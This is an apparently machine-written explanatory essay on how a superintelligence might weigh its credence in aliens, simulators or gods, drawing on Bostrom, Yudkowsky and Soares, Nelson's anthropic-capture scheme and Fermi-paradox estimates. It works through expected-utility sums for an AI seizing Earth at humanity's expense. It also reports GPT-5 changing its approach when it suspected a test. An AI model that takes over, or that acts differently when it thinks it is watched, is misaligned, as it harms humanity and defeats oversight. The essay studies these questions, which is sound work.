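# Whether a superintelligence should assign credence to more powerful beings, and what it should do about it

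## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A superintelligence is an artificial agent far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. There might still be a more powerful being, meaning any agent, natural or supernatural, that could override or outmatch it. Candidates include older civilizations elsewhere in the universe, the operators of a simulation in which it runs, and a god, and the superintelligence might have no direct sign of any of them. Discussions of how a superintelligence would behave usually treat it as the strongest party in any situation, because they consider only humans as the other parties. The question is how much credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) a superintelligence should give to the existence of a more powerful being, and whether that credence should change what it does.

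Most of the literature considers an AI that could take control of Earth and that humans can no longer stop. Control would give it the planet's matter, energy and computers to use for whatever goal it has. Before acting, the AI considers whether a stronger being is watching, or will find out later, and would object. If the chance seems serious, the AI may hold back, or take control but leave humans unharmed; if it seems negligible, only the AI's own values restrain it. Some people concerned with AI safety have therefore hoped that an AI's uncertainty about stronger beings could serve as a last safeguard.

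### Five classes of more powerful being

The most ordinary candidates are intelligences that arose earlier and elsewhere, under the physical laws we know. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credits such beings with superintelligent AI of their own, efficient space travel, self-replicating probes and the capacity to run vast numbers of simulations. But a head start does not guarantee superiority. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long written about the dangers of AI, argue in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that technology in this universe almost surely has a limit and that a superintelligence would approach it quickly. On that view, an older intelligence might hold more territory than a newcomer but probably wouldn't have much better technology.

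Simulators are whoever runs the computation in which a simulated world exists. They can alter or stop that world, so their advantage does not depend on better weapons or more territory. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) point out that humans make computer games full of dragons although there are none in human history, and infer that a wholly non-human civilization could be simulating a human one. Their definition of a simulation requires no operator, so a random process could in principle produce one. The claim that this world is a simulation is therefore separate from the claim that somebody runs it, although most writers treat them as one.

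Some theories in physics imply other universes, or other branches of this one. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, for instance, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. Advanced civilizations in those places could be more powerful than anything possible here, if their physical laws allow it. No signal from them could reach the agent, so they could matter to it only if one agent can matter to another without signals.

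Supernatural beings are another class. A powerful deity would meet any reasonable definition of a more powerful being and, unlike the others, would not be limited by distance or energy.

The remaining class contains beings that nobody has yet conceived of. Leaving it out amounts to giving it a credence of exactly zero. A careful reasoner in 1700 could have listed God, angels and the inhabitants of other planets, but would probably not have listed the operators of a digital computer. A superintelligence would have more concepts than we do, but it could still fail to conceive of some possible beings.

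These classes overlap because, as Bostrom allows, a simulator may live in a universe with different laws. The agent therefore cannot simply add its credences together. If it gives 0.3 to simulators and 0.2 to inhabitants of other universes, its credence that at least one of the two exists is between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on how much the two possibilities overlap. Bostrom also counts superintelligences that humans will create in the future. For the agent in our case, such a superintelligence is either itself or a rival.

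### Existence, influence and concern

A more powerful being gives the agent a reason to act differently only if it exists, can affect the agent or something the agent values, and cares what the agent does. People often infer the last condition from the first. Bostrom treats them separately, arguing that powerful beings probably exist, then allowing that there may be regions they do not control, and then considering whether they would care about those regions. The table, which mostly follows Bostrom, shows how much the classes of beings differ in their ability to affect the agent or what it values.

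| Class | How it could affect the agent | What might prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Older intelligences | Probes, signals or arrival in person | Distance |
| Simulators | Altering the simulated world or ending it | A purpose that requires non-interference |
| Inhabitants of other universes or branches | Only through predictions of what the agent does, unless they are also simulators | No physical contact is possible |
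| Supernatural beings | Intervention anywhere, or judgment after this life | Reasons to leave agents free |
| Beings not yet conceived of | Unknown | Unknown |

A being that can intervene may choose not to. Bostrom gives the example of a couple who hope their child will choose to take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees this choice. They care about the outcome, but they decline out of respect for the child's autonomy. Influence can also begin late. A civilization that no one can reach today may meet a stronger one in a million years, and on some theological views God shapes a soul's fate more directly after its earthly life.

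A powerful being may care directly about how the agent acts, for example out of benevolence towards the humans whom the agent might harm. It may also care instrumentally, because a second powerful being will model the agent and adjust its own conduct accordingly. Either kind of concern could favour sparing humans or harming them. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that an alien might, for some reason, be very upset if the AI did *not* kill the humans.

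The agent has to multiply its credences in these conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives 0.9 to the existence of some more powerful being, 0.1 to that being's ability to affect it if the being exists, and 0.05 to the being's objecting to harm to humans if both are true. The credence that matters for the decision is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0045, a little under one in 200. If the agent also gives 0.003 to a being that would punish it equally hard for sparing humans, most of that cancels out. So an agent can be nearly certain that a more powerful being exists and still get little guidance from that belief about what to do.

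### The concepts behind the calculation

The bets an agent would accept reveal its credences. An agent with a credence of 0.25 that a coin is biased regards a bet on bias at odds of three to one against as fair, because it expects to win three units a quarter of the time and lose one unit otherwise, which breaks even on average.

An agent's prior is its credence in a claim before it considers a given piece of evidence. A doctor who knows that one patient in a hundred has a certain disease starts with a prior of 0.01 before reading a patient's test result. There is no comparable frequency data for gods or simulators, so the agent has to set its prior some other way, and much of the disagreement starts with how it should do so.

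Bayes' rule then tells the agent how far to move. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

An AI might wonder whether its current task is a test staged by its developers, with a prior of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. It then notices a placeholder name in a document, and it knows that such names appear in 60 percent of tests and 5 percent of real tasks. The name is 12 times as likely in a test, so the odds become 12 to 4 and the credence rises to 0.75. Real systems make inferences of roughly this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a finding by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach as a result. By the same rule, an observation that is equally likely whether or not a simulator exists has a ratio of 1 and leaves the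 credence unchanged.

In standard decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose seizing Earth at humanity's expense is worth 100 to the agent if nobody objects and −900 if a stronger being punishes it, while sparing humans is worth 20 in either case. If the agent's credence in punishment is *p*, seizing Earth has an expected utility of 100 − 1,000*p*, which is greater than 20 whenever *p* is below 0.08. The credence in the earlier example was 0.0045, so the agent would seize Earth.

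That result is sensitive to the payoffs. If the agent gives up almost nothing by sparing humans, so that restraint is worth 99 instead of 20, the threshold falls to 0.001 and the same credence of 0.0045 is enough to hold the agent back. Increasing the punishment to −100,000 has a similar effect. How much the agent gives up and how severe the punishment is can each matter as much as the probability.

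So far the being has affected the agent causally, as when a simulator deletes a file or an alien fleet arrives. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do in return. For example, one agent might want gardens to exist anywhere, but control a dry region with clear skies. Another agent, which the first can never contact, wants telescopes but controls a wet, overcast region. Both would do better if the first built telescopes and the second planted gardens. If each can work out how the other reasons, each may do its part because it expects the other to do the same. This requires accurate prediction, and both agents must care about what exists in places they will never see. An agent that wants gardens only in its own region has nothing to gain. Whether a rational agent should enter such arrangements is disputed.

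### Two opposed positions

Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host," a being or set of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of existence. He gives several independent reasons, including the simulation argument and the possibility that the universe is infinite. He adds that the host may have norms, that humans would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect them, and that any superintelligence we build should respect them too.

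Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a superintelligence might worry a little about simulators or about older minds elsewhere in the universe. But they see no particular reason for such beings to care what it does to humans, and they "highly doubt" that any such idea is plausible enough to make it spare us.

Bostrom's most confident claim is that a host probably exists, while Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that it has no evident interest in human survival. One could accept both claims. The two sides do disagree about what a new superintelligence should do. Bostrom thinks the mere possibility of norms gives it reason for humility, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the competing possibilities leave it free to follow its goals. Neither side puts a number on its conclusion, and neither text is a full treatment. Bostrom's is a draft in outline form, and Yudkowsky and Soares make their case in a long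 footnote to a reply about the proposal that developers could fool an AI by training it inside nested simulations.

### How the debate developed

The debate drew on earlier work in philosophy. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom argued that we are almost certainly simulated unless civilizations like ours nearly always die out early or decline to simulate their ancestors. A year later the philosopher Adam Elga considered a villain, Dr. Evil, who learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should surrender because he cannot tell whether he is the duplicate.

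Rolf Nelson applied the same uncertainty to AI in 2007 on SL4, an early mailing list about superintelligence. He imagined a rogue AI that wants only to finish a long calculation and is about to convert the Earth into computing hardware for it. Nelson proposed that people publicly promise to re-create this AI if a friendly AI arrives instead, giving it the beliefs and observations it would have had and running it to the moment of decision. They would switch it off if it moved to destroy humanity and let it complete its calculation if it relented. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure that it was not the copy.

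Nelson thought the scheme would probably fail but that trying it still had some value. His blog post *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists ways it could fail. The AI might ignore coercion as a matter of policy, other simulation arguments might outweigh this one in the AI's calculations, or the people who made the promise might not keep it. He also observed that humans never change their behavior in response to simulation arguments, and that the reasons might also apply to other powerful minds.

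Bostrom discussed the idea as "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, classes it as a method for controlling an AI's capabilities. The subject stayed marginal until 2024, when Bostrom circulated his draft on the cosmic host and an online dispute over whether a victorious AI would leave humans alive revived Nelson's scheme, with more emphasis on rewarding good conduct than on punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares responded in 2025. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) goes further and proposes that developers instill a "Simulation Theology" in AI systems, according to which harming humanity makes the simulators more likely to intervene or end the simulation. The paper acknowledges that the strength of this deterrent depends on the AI's credence in the doctrine, so it would have no effect on an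 AI that does not believe the doctrine.

### The order of the steps

The agent has to start with a prior for each class of being, including the class it cannot describe. It then updates on what it observes, such as a sky with no visible engineering. Next it has to ask whether it is simulated, and the answer can weaken the evidence it has just used. For example, Turchin and colleagues note that if Earth and its record of progress are part of a simulation, the steady growth of computing power there cannot show that advanced civilizations have computers to spare.

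The agent only then has a credence to weigh against the costs and benefits of an act. If some being might promise or threaten something unlimited, the ordinary calculation no longer works, and the agent needs a rule for such cases. Bargaining comes last because the agent cannot choose terms until it has some idea of who might be on the other side and what they might want. An agent that started with the worst punishment it could imagine would base how seriously it took the threat on the threat's size.

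## Setting a starting probability

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a credence of zero to anything that logic alone does not rule out, even though an agent that gives zero to gods or simulators never has to consider them again. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be wrong. Philosophers call nearly the same idea regularity. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) states it as the principle that a rational agent has credence 0 in a claim only if the agent is already certain that the claim is false.

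### Whether zero is permissible

The best-known argument for regularity comes from Bayes' rule, in which the evidence multiplies the prior odds. Suppose the stars move overnight and spell out the agent's source code, and suppose this is 10³⁰ times as likely if a simulator exists as if none does. An agent that began with odds of 1 to 10¹² ends with odds of 10¹⁸ to 1 in favour of a simulator. An agent that began at zero stays at zero. It has to explain the observation some other way, such as by faults in its telescopes, and a superintelligence would be very good at finding such explanations. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Easwaran quotes, thought that such stubbornness was enough to make an agent unreasonable.

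Another argument uses bets. An agent with credence 0 in a claim should regard zero as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, so it should be willing to give such tickets away. But if the agent is not certain that the claim is false, giving one away could lose it a dollar and could never gain it anything, which no sensible agent would regard as fair. Easwaran replies that an agent need not decide every bet by multiplying credence by stakes. When the expected value is exactly zero, the agent can break the tie by noticing that one side of the bet could lose money and could not gain any.

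The critics' main examples involve infinity. Timothy Williamson considers a fair coin tossed infinitely many times. Let *x* be the agent's credence that every toss lands heads. Williamson argues that the agent should also have credence *x* that every toss *from the second onwards* lands heads, because those tosses are also an endless run of fair tosses. But for every toss to land heads, the first must land heads, which has a probability of ½, and so must all the rest. So *x* = *x*/2, which means *x* = 0, although an endless run of heads is possible. Lewis and Brian Skyrms had hoped to save regularity with infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. Infinitesimals do not solve this problem, because half of an infinitesimal is a different infinitesimal.

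Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, rejects this argument because he holds that, once infinitesimals are allowed, shifting the sequence by one toss can change its probability. Mancosu and Massas report that new theories of infinitesimal probability have given regularity's defenders new hope. However, *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) raises a more general obstacle by proving that if the set of possibilities is large enough, no assignment of probabilities can give every possibility more than zero, even with infinitesimals.

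Easwaran accepts that some possible claims have credence zero but denies that a zero must be permanent. On several theories of probability, an agent can have a definite credence in one claim *given* another, even if it gives the second claim a credence of zero. Such an agent can raise a credence from zero, but only by learning something to which it had also given zero. This helps little in the example of the stars. An agent that gives even a tiny positive credence to moving stars, perhaps because telescopes fail, will still give simulators a credence of zero after seeing the stars move.

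Alan Hájek argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* that regularity conflicts with standard decision theory. Regularity requires positive credence in every coherent hypothesis, including those that promise infinite rewards. Every option then has infinite expected utility, and an agent can no longer choose between them. In a 2022 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that giving zero credence to a strange offer of unlimited value seems theoretically irrational, because the evidence against it is not that decisive, but that giving it any more seems practically irrational. For practical purposes he leaned towards zero.

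None of these objections gives the agent a good reason to assign zero to a whole class of more powerful beings. Williamson's example concerns a single outcome among infinitely many, whereas "some simulator exists" is a broad claim that could be true in countless ways. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, says that endless coin tosses do not come up in scientific practice and argues that ordinary probability can preserve enough regularity for the cases that do. Hájek's objection is more serious, but it concerns what the agent should do with a small credence. The agent could respond by changing how it acts on small credences while keeping the credence that the evidence supports.

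Many theologians hold that God's existence is either necessary or impossible. If they are right, a version of regularity that covers only contingent claims does not apply to it. Easwaran's version does, because it depends on what the agent is certain of. Under that version, an agent that has not proved God impossible may not assign God's existence a probability of zero. Hájek and Jackson similarly note in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that a probability of zero looks like complete certainty that God does not exist, and that the evidence does not seem strong enough for that.

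### Counting bits

Regularity requires only that a credence be above zero. A credence of 0.4 satisfies it, and so does one in a googolplex. Regularity also cannot require equal credences. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco 2025) gives the example of a lottery in which every natural number has the same chance of winning. If each number gets the same positive probability, however small, enough of them add up to more than 1. Possible gods are at least as numerous as the natural numbers, so an agent that wants to give each of them a positive credence has to give most of them less and less. The agent could give the first god on some list ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on, but then it needs a reason for the order of the list.

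The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions a higher starting probability. The agent writes each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the observations the agent would make if the hypothesis were true, and gives the program a weight that halves with every extra bit. Suppose one program describes the laws of physics, and its rival describes the same laws plus a being that sometimes intervenes. If the rival needs 40 more bits, it starts 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times less likely.

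Forty bits is only about five characters of ordinary text, too few to specify a being's powers, goals and habits of intervention, so any particular god of this kind starts far below one in a trillion. The class as a whole can be more probable than any one member. If 2²⁰ different beings, about a million, each need 40 extra bits, their combined weight is 2⁻²⁰ of the rival hypothesis's, or about one in a million. Showing that each named god is extremely improbable therefore doesn't show that "some god exists" is equally improbable.

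Evidence can also overcome a very low starting probability, though not a starting probability of zero. An observation that is twice as likely under the longer hypothesis cancels one bit of its disadvantage, so 40 independent observations of that strength would make the two hypotheses equally probable, even from a starting disadvantage of about a trillion to one.

The classes of being differ in how many extra bits they need. A program that produces stars, planets and life on Earth will also produce stars, planets and life elsewhere unless it includes extra instructions to prevent this. Older alien intelligences may therefore need no extra bits, because the length of the program counts, not the size of the universe it generates. However, the program must also pick out the agent's own observations from everything else it generates, which takes more bits in a larger universe. Simulators are an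 intermediate case. The description of our world might also be short if the simulators' universe has simple laws that lead to computers and simulations, but it will be longer if the program has to specify the simulators' universe and our laws separately.

The universal prior has three limits here. First, even a superintelligence cannot compute it. No general method can tell whether a program is the shortest one that produces a set of observations, so the agent would have to use the shortest programs it has found. Someone might always find a shorter one, which would change the ranking of hypotheses.

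The bit count also depends on the language in which the agent writes its programs. A language with a single symbol for "omnipotent creator" can express theism in few bits. A theorem limits how much the length of a hypothesis's shortest description can differ between any two general-purpose programming languages. The limit is a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But a translator of only 200 bits allows the weight of a hypothesis to change by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Plentiful data, as in physics, eventually outweigh any such factor, but the data about gods are sparse and disputed, so the initial choice of language may largely determine the answer. Two superintelligences with different internal languages could both follow Solomonoff's rule and still disagree about gods for a very long time.

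Finally, the universal prior covers only computable hypotheses. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. No program could reproduce the behavior of a god that could answer every such question, so the universal prior gives this god a probability of zero. If the god did answer questions, the agent would not notice that a hypothesis was missing from its list. Some program reproduces any finite record of answers, so the agent would believe in one computable imitation of the god after another, and each would fail at some later answer. Perhaps nothing uncomputable exists, but an agent using this prior assumes so from the start, and no amount of evidence will lead it to question that assumption.

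### Whether an unlimited God is a simple hypothesis

The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne thinks that theism deserves a fairly high starting probability because it is simple. By simplicity he means few entities and few kinds of properties, and he also prefers properties without arbitrary limits. He thinks scientists are right to prefer the hypothesis that a particle has zero mass to one that gives it some odd, tiny mass, if both fit the data equally well. Likewise, any limit on a being's power, knowledge or freedom would raise the question of why the limit is there, so he thinks a being without such limits is simpler. Swinburne adds that perfect goodness follows from the other properties, because a being that knows what is good and can't be distracted by irrational desires will do it.

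If Swinburne is right, the agent should give the God of traditional theism more credence than any one of the countless limited gods. That would be useful to the agent, since a perfectly good God presumably objects to the destruction of humanity.

Paul Draper objects that Swinburne has the wrong measure. He argues that a hypothesis's probability before any evidence depends mainly on how much it claims and how well its parts fit together. He starts with two very general, symmetrical hypotheses: that the physical world came first and produced minds, and that something mental came first and produced the physical world. He sees no reason to favour either before looking at evidence. Since both could be false, each should get less than ½. Traditional theism is one specific version of the second hypothesis, so it gets only part of that hypothesis's probability. In other versions, the first mind might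 care mostly about beauty, or about nothing that happens on Earth. On this account, even if the prior for a supernatural mind is fairly high, the prior for one that would protect humans is much lower.

Graham Oppy argues that naturalism, the view that natural things are all there is, is simpler than theism, because theists believe in the natural world and also in God. He concludes that we should prefer naturalism unless some evidence favours theism. This argument is strong if simplicity means fewer things, but less decisive if it means a shorter description, because adding an entity can shorten the description of the whole. For example, once physicists assumed that gases were made of atoms, they could derive many separate gas laws from one theory.

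For an agent that uses the universal prior, theism's starting probability depends largely on whether adding God to the hypothesis lets the agent remove something else. If someone could derive the laws of physics from the choices of a perfectly good being, the agent could leave those laws out of its description, and theism might be shorter than naturalism. But nobody has derived physical facts such as the mass of the electron this way. Until somebody does, the theist's program has to include all the physics in the naturalist's program, plus a description of God.

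Swinburne gets some support from computer science. Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideally intelligent agent, AIXI, fits on a single line. AIXI considers every computable world it might be in, weights each by the universal prior, and chooses the acts that lead to the most reward. A realistic intelligence would take far longer to describe, because the description would have to include its shortcuts and limits. So for intelligence, at least, having no limits does seem simpler. But that lack of limits makes AIXI uncomputable, and the universal prior assigns zero probability to uncomputable beings. AIXI's definition also doesn't specify what earns it reward, so a short definition of unlimited intelligence leaves open whether the being cares about anything in particular.

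These disputes leave a wide range of starting probabilities. An agent persuaded by Swinburne might start traditional theism at several percent or more, while one that applies the universal prior mechanically might start it at a number with hundreds of zeros after the decimal point. A careful agent would be uncertain which method is right, so it would average their priors, weighted by its credence in each method. If it gives Swinburne's approach a credence of 0.1 and that approach implies a prior of 0.05, the average is at least 0.005, however low the priors from the other methods are.

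### Beings nobody has conceived of

A method that works from a list of possible beings cannot assign a probability to a being that is not on the list. Philosophers of science face the same problem with theories, since the true one may not have occurred to any scientist yet. Bayesian convergence theorems show that an agent's credences approach the truth as data accumulate. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* explains that these theorems assume the truth is among the hypotheses the agent started with. If it is not, the standard rules don't let the agent readjust its assumptions, even when they begin to look faulty.

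The usual remedy is to give some positive credence to a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. If the credences in the listed possibilities already added up to 1, the reasoner in 1700 who had never thought of a digital computer would have none left for simulators when someone proposed them. With a catch-all of 0.05, the reasoner could move perhaps 0.02 of it to the new hypothesis and leave 0.03 for whatever comes next. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much to move, because the reasoner has learned about a new possibility and has not observed anything.

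Greco explains why many philosophers are dissatisfied with catch-alls. It is very hard to justify any particular probability for a catch-all, and harder still to say how probable an observation would be if the catch-all were true. Newtonian mechanics and general relativity both make predictions about the orbit of Mercury, but "some theory that nobody has thought of" makes none. For the same reason, it is hard to say what an act would be worth if the catch-all were true.

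Wesley Salmon suggested avoiding part of this problem by comparing only the hypotheses on the list. The odds of simulators against older aliens do not depend on how large the catch-all is. Such comparisons are enough for choosing between theories, but an agent deciding how to act also needs an absolute credence, because a threshold such as the 0.08 in the earlier example applies to that.

The track record of new candidates helps somewhat in setting the size of the catch-all. Since 1700, people have added simulators and the inhabitants of other universes to the list. If each century or so brings a serious new candidate, a catch-all of one in a billion looks far too small. But the record only shows how often people think of new kinds of being, not how often those beings turn out to exist, and so far none has. A superintelligence might also exhaust the possibilities much faster than humans do.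 If a long and thorough search turned up no new candidates, the superintelligence would have reason to reduce the catch-all, though never to zero.

Greco himself prefers to do without the catch-all, because he thinks reasoners with limited computing power have to simplify. A poker player considers the 52 standard cards and ignores the possibility that the opponent holds an "earl of quills," which effectively gives it a probability of zero. Being open-minded then means being ready to rebuild the simplified picture when something unexpected happens. A superintelligence has much more computing power than a poker player, but the argument still applies to it. Greco cites George Cooper's proof that exact Bayesian inference belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method, and the number of possibilities grows faster than any computer's capacity can.

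Greco's advice works well for an agent that will get another chance. An agent that is about to destroy humanity cannot undo the act if it later discovers a possibility it had missed. Before an irreversible act, it would do better to keep an explicit catch-all hypothesis, even with an arbitrary probability, than to rely on correcting itself later.

### Bostrom's routes to a cosmic host

So far each class has had its own prior. Bostrom combines them, reasoning that a cosmic host is more likely because there are several ways for one to exist.

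The simulation hypothesis is one reason to think more powerful beings might exist, because if we are in a simulation there is at least one simulator. The size of the universe is another. If space is flat or open, has roughly the same contents everywhere, and does not loop back on itself, then it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. Even a finite universe could be large enough to make some very likely. In the part we can observe, however, Bostrom says alien civilizations are far from certain and arguably not even likely. More powerful beings could also exist in other universes, since some theories of cosmic inflation predict a vast number of universes and string theory seems to allow many different kinds. Bostrom also counts supernatural beings and future superintelligences, though if the agent is itself a superintelligence, only stronger rivals or successors would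 count among the latter.

Separate routes add up in a simple way if they are independent, meaning that learning whether one is real would not change the credence in the others. The agent calculates the chance that all of them fail and subtracts it from 1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it gives 0.3 to simulators, 0.1 to older intelligences and 0.01 to supernatural beings. Then

1 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.99) = 1 − 0.624 ≈ 0.38

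The agent should assign a probability of 0.38 that at least one of these beings exists, noticeably more than it assigns to any single class. The most probable class accounts for most of the 0.38, as the table shows.

| Change to the credences | Total |
|---|---|
| None (0.3, 0.1, 0.01) | 0.38 |
| Halve the largest, to 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Halve the middle one, to 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Remove the smallest | 0.37 |
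| Double the smallest, to 0.02 | 0.38 |

An agent with limited time should work on its largest credence first. Doubling or halving a credence of 0.01 barely changes the total. Adding more routes raises the total much only if they are reasonably probable. Ten more routes at 0.001 each would raise it by less than 0.01.

The routes are probably not independent, though. A vast universe contains more civilizations that could run simulations, so evidence for a vast universe is also some evidence for simulators. Suppose the agent assigns 0.5 to the universe being large enough to contain advanced civilizations. It assigns 0.5 to being in a simulation if the universe is that large, and 0.1 if it is not. Its overall credence in simulators is then 0.3. If it treated the two routes as independent, its total credence in more powerful beings would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65. The correct total is 0.5 + (0.5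 × 0.1) = 0.55, because the universe is also vast in many of the cases where a simulator exists.

Bostrom's own discussion of quantum physics contains a striking example of dependence. He imagines that a quantum event with two equally likely outcomes determines whether a simulator arises, and that any simulator would run a vast number of simulations. If only one outcome really happens, we should give about 0.5 to being in a simulation. On the many-worlds interpretation both outcomes happen, in different branches. Say that each branch contains one original history, and that one branch also contains 1,000 simulated copies. Weighting each branch by ½, the simulated histories count for 500 and the originals for 1, so the credence in being simulated rises to 500/501, or 0.998. A change of opinion about physics has nearly doubled the credence for a different route. (Bostrom adds that the expected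 number of simulated copies, weighted in this way, is the same on both interpretations, so someone who cares about the overall number may have no reason to act differently.)

He also discusses the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule under which one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. He does not count it as a separate route because it would not itself make any being exist. An agent should raise its credence in several of the routes if it accepts the assumption and lower it if it rejects the assumption. Because the same assumption affects all of these credences in the same direction, errors in it do not cancel out across the routes.

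Dependence can also increase the total, if the classes are rival explanations and only one of them can be real. Depending on the overlap, the three illustrative credences give a total between 0.3 and 0.41, so assuming independence changes the total by at most 0.08. An error in the largest credence could easily change it by more.

A single route can therefore be enough to support Bostrom's conclusion that a host probably exists. If the universe is infinite and has similar contents everywhere, any nonzero chance that a civilization becomes extremely advanced implies that infinitely many do. An agent that assigns 0.8 to such a universe must assign at least 0.8 to the existence of more powerful beings, provided that some of those civilizations are more powerful than it could ever become. If it also assigns 0.3 to simulators and 0.01 to gods, and treats all three possibilities as independent,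 the probability of more powerful beings is 0.86. But nearly all the civilizations in an infinite universe are too far away ever to reach the agent. If it counts only simulators and gods, which could intervene wherever it is, the probability falls to 0.31.

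## Updating on what the agent can observe

A superintelligence that looks for more powerful beings and finds none has learned something only if the search would probably have found them if they existed. An empty result that was about equally likely whether or not they exist barely changes the agent's credence, however thorough the search.

### When silence counts as evidence

Suppose the agent gives 0.1 to the existence of an older civilization nearby, and thinks that such a civilization would leave visible traces with probability 0.9. It surveys the neighbourhood and sees nothing. Either the civilization exists and left no visible trace, which had a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or it does not exist, which had a probability of 0.9. The new credence is

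0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percent.

An empty survey does not lower the probability of a civilization that would leave no trace, because the sky looks the same with or without it. The survey can even raise that probability slightly. Suppose the agent had also given 0.1 to a perfectly hidden civilization, and thought that at most one of the two existed. The empty survey would raise the probability of the hidden one to 0.11. The agent would then consider a hidden neighbour ten times as likely as a conspicuous one, although it had initially considered them equally likely.

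The agent may also be wrong about what traces look like. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, 2018) distinguish failures that affect single observations from failures that affect all of them. Repeated searches overcome the first kind, since a telescope that misses half of all signals is very unlikely to miss a hundred in a row. They do not help if advanced technology is invisible to that kind of telescope. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to such a blind spot, the probability of an empty survey if the beings exist becomes 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28, and its credence falls only to about 3 percent. No number of further searches of the same kind could lower it below about 2.2 percent.

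Finding no sign of more powerful beings can lower the agent's credence in older intelligences that are close and conspicuous, and in gods who would make themselves known. It does little to lower the credence in older intelligences that hide or whose light has not yet arrived, or in gods who stay out of sight. The sky would look the same with or without simulators who never intervene, so astronomy barely changes the credence in them. Inhabitants of other universes cannot send a signal, but evidence about cosmic inflation could change the credence that other universes exist. All the agent can conclude about beings nobody has conceived of is that none has yet done anything conspicuous here.

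### The Fermi paradox

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. By most estimates, a civilization could settle the galaxy in around ten million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Many scientists have found it paradoxical that a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars shows no sign of other civilizations.

People who expect other civilizations to exist usually rely on the Drake equation, which gives the expected number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction that have planets, the number of habitable planets per star with planets, the fractions of those on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology appear, and the number of years a civilization stays detectable.

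Sandberg and colleagues argue that the paradox arises because people enter a single best guess for each factor. In their simplified example, each of nine factors could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If the agent uses the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine, the chance of a civilization at any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it contains none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if the agent draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy turns out empty 21 percent of the time. The midpoint calculation leaves out the draws in which several factors are very small at once.

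The real uncertainty is far wider, mostly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues give the rate at which life arises on a habitable planet a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Their average for the number of civilizations in the galaxy is 27 million, but their median is 0.32. They then update separately on several kinds of negative evidence. In the table, the observable universe is the region from which light has had time to reach us.

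| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No interstellar civilization has spread to our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Listening to nearby stars changes the estimate little because it covers so few stars. The absence of settlers changes it a great deal, because one expanding civilization anywhere in the galaxy would have had time to reach us. The last row is reliable only if we would notice settlers. The figures count civilizations of any strength, so the chance of one that could outmatch a superintelligence is lower.

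Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, think these figures overstate the chance that we are alone. Astronomers have generally followed the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued that observers can only find themselves where life arose, so our existence is no evidence that life arises easily. Baak and Snoek side with a critic of Carter, Daniel Whitmire, who holds that we should judge the evidence as it would have looked beforehand. A long run of heads, for example, is evidence for a two-headed coin even though the run has already happened. They therefore discard any estimate below 0.051 civilizations in the observable universe, because it would have given humanity less than a 5 percent chance of appearing. In their reconstruction, before any update on the silent sky, this lowers the share of estimates that imply we are alone from 48 to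 32 percent for the galaxy and from 26 to 2.4 percent for the observable universe.

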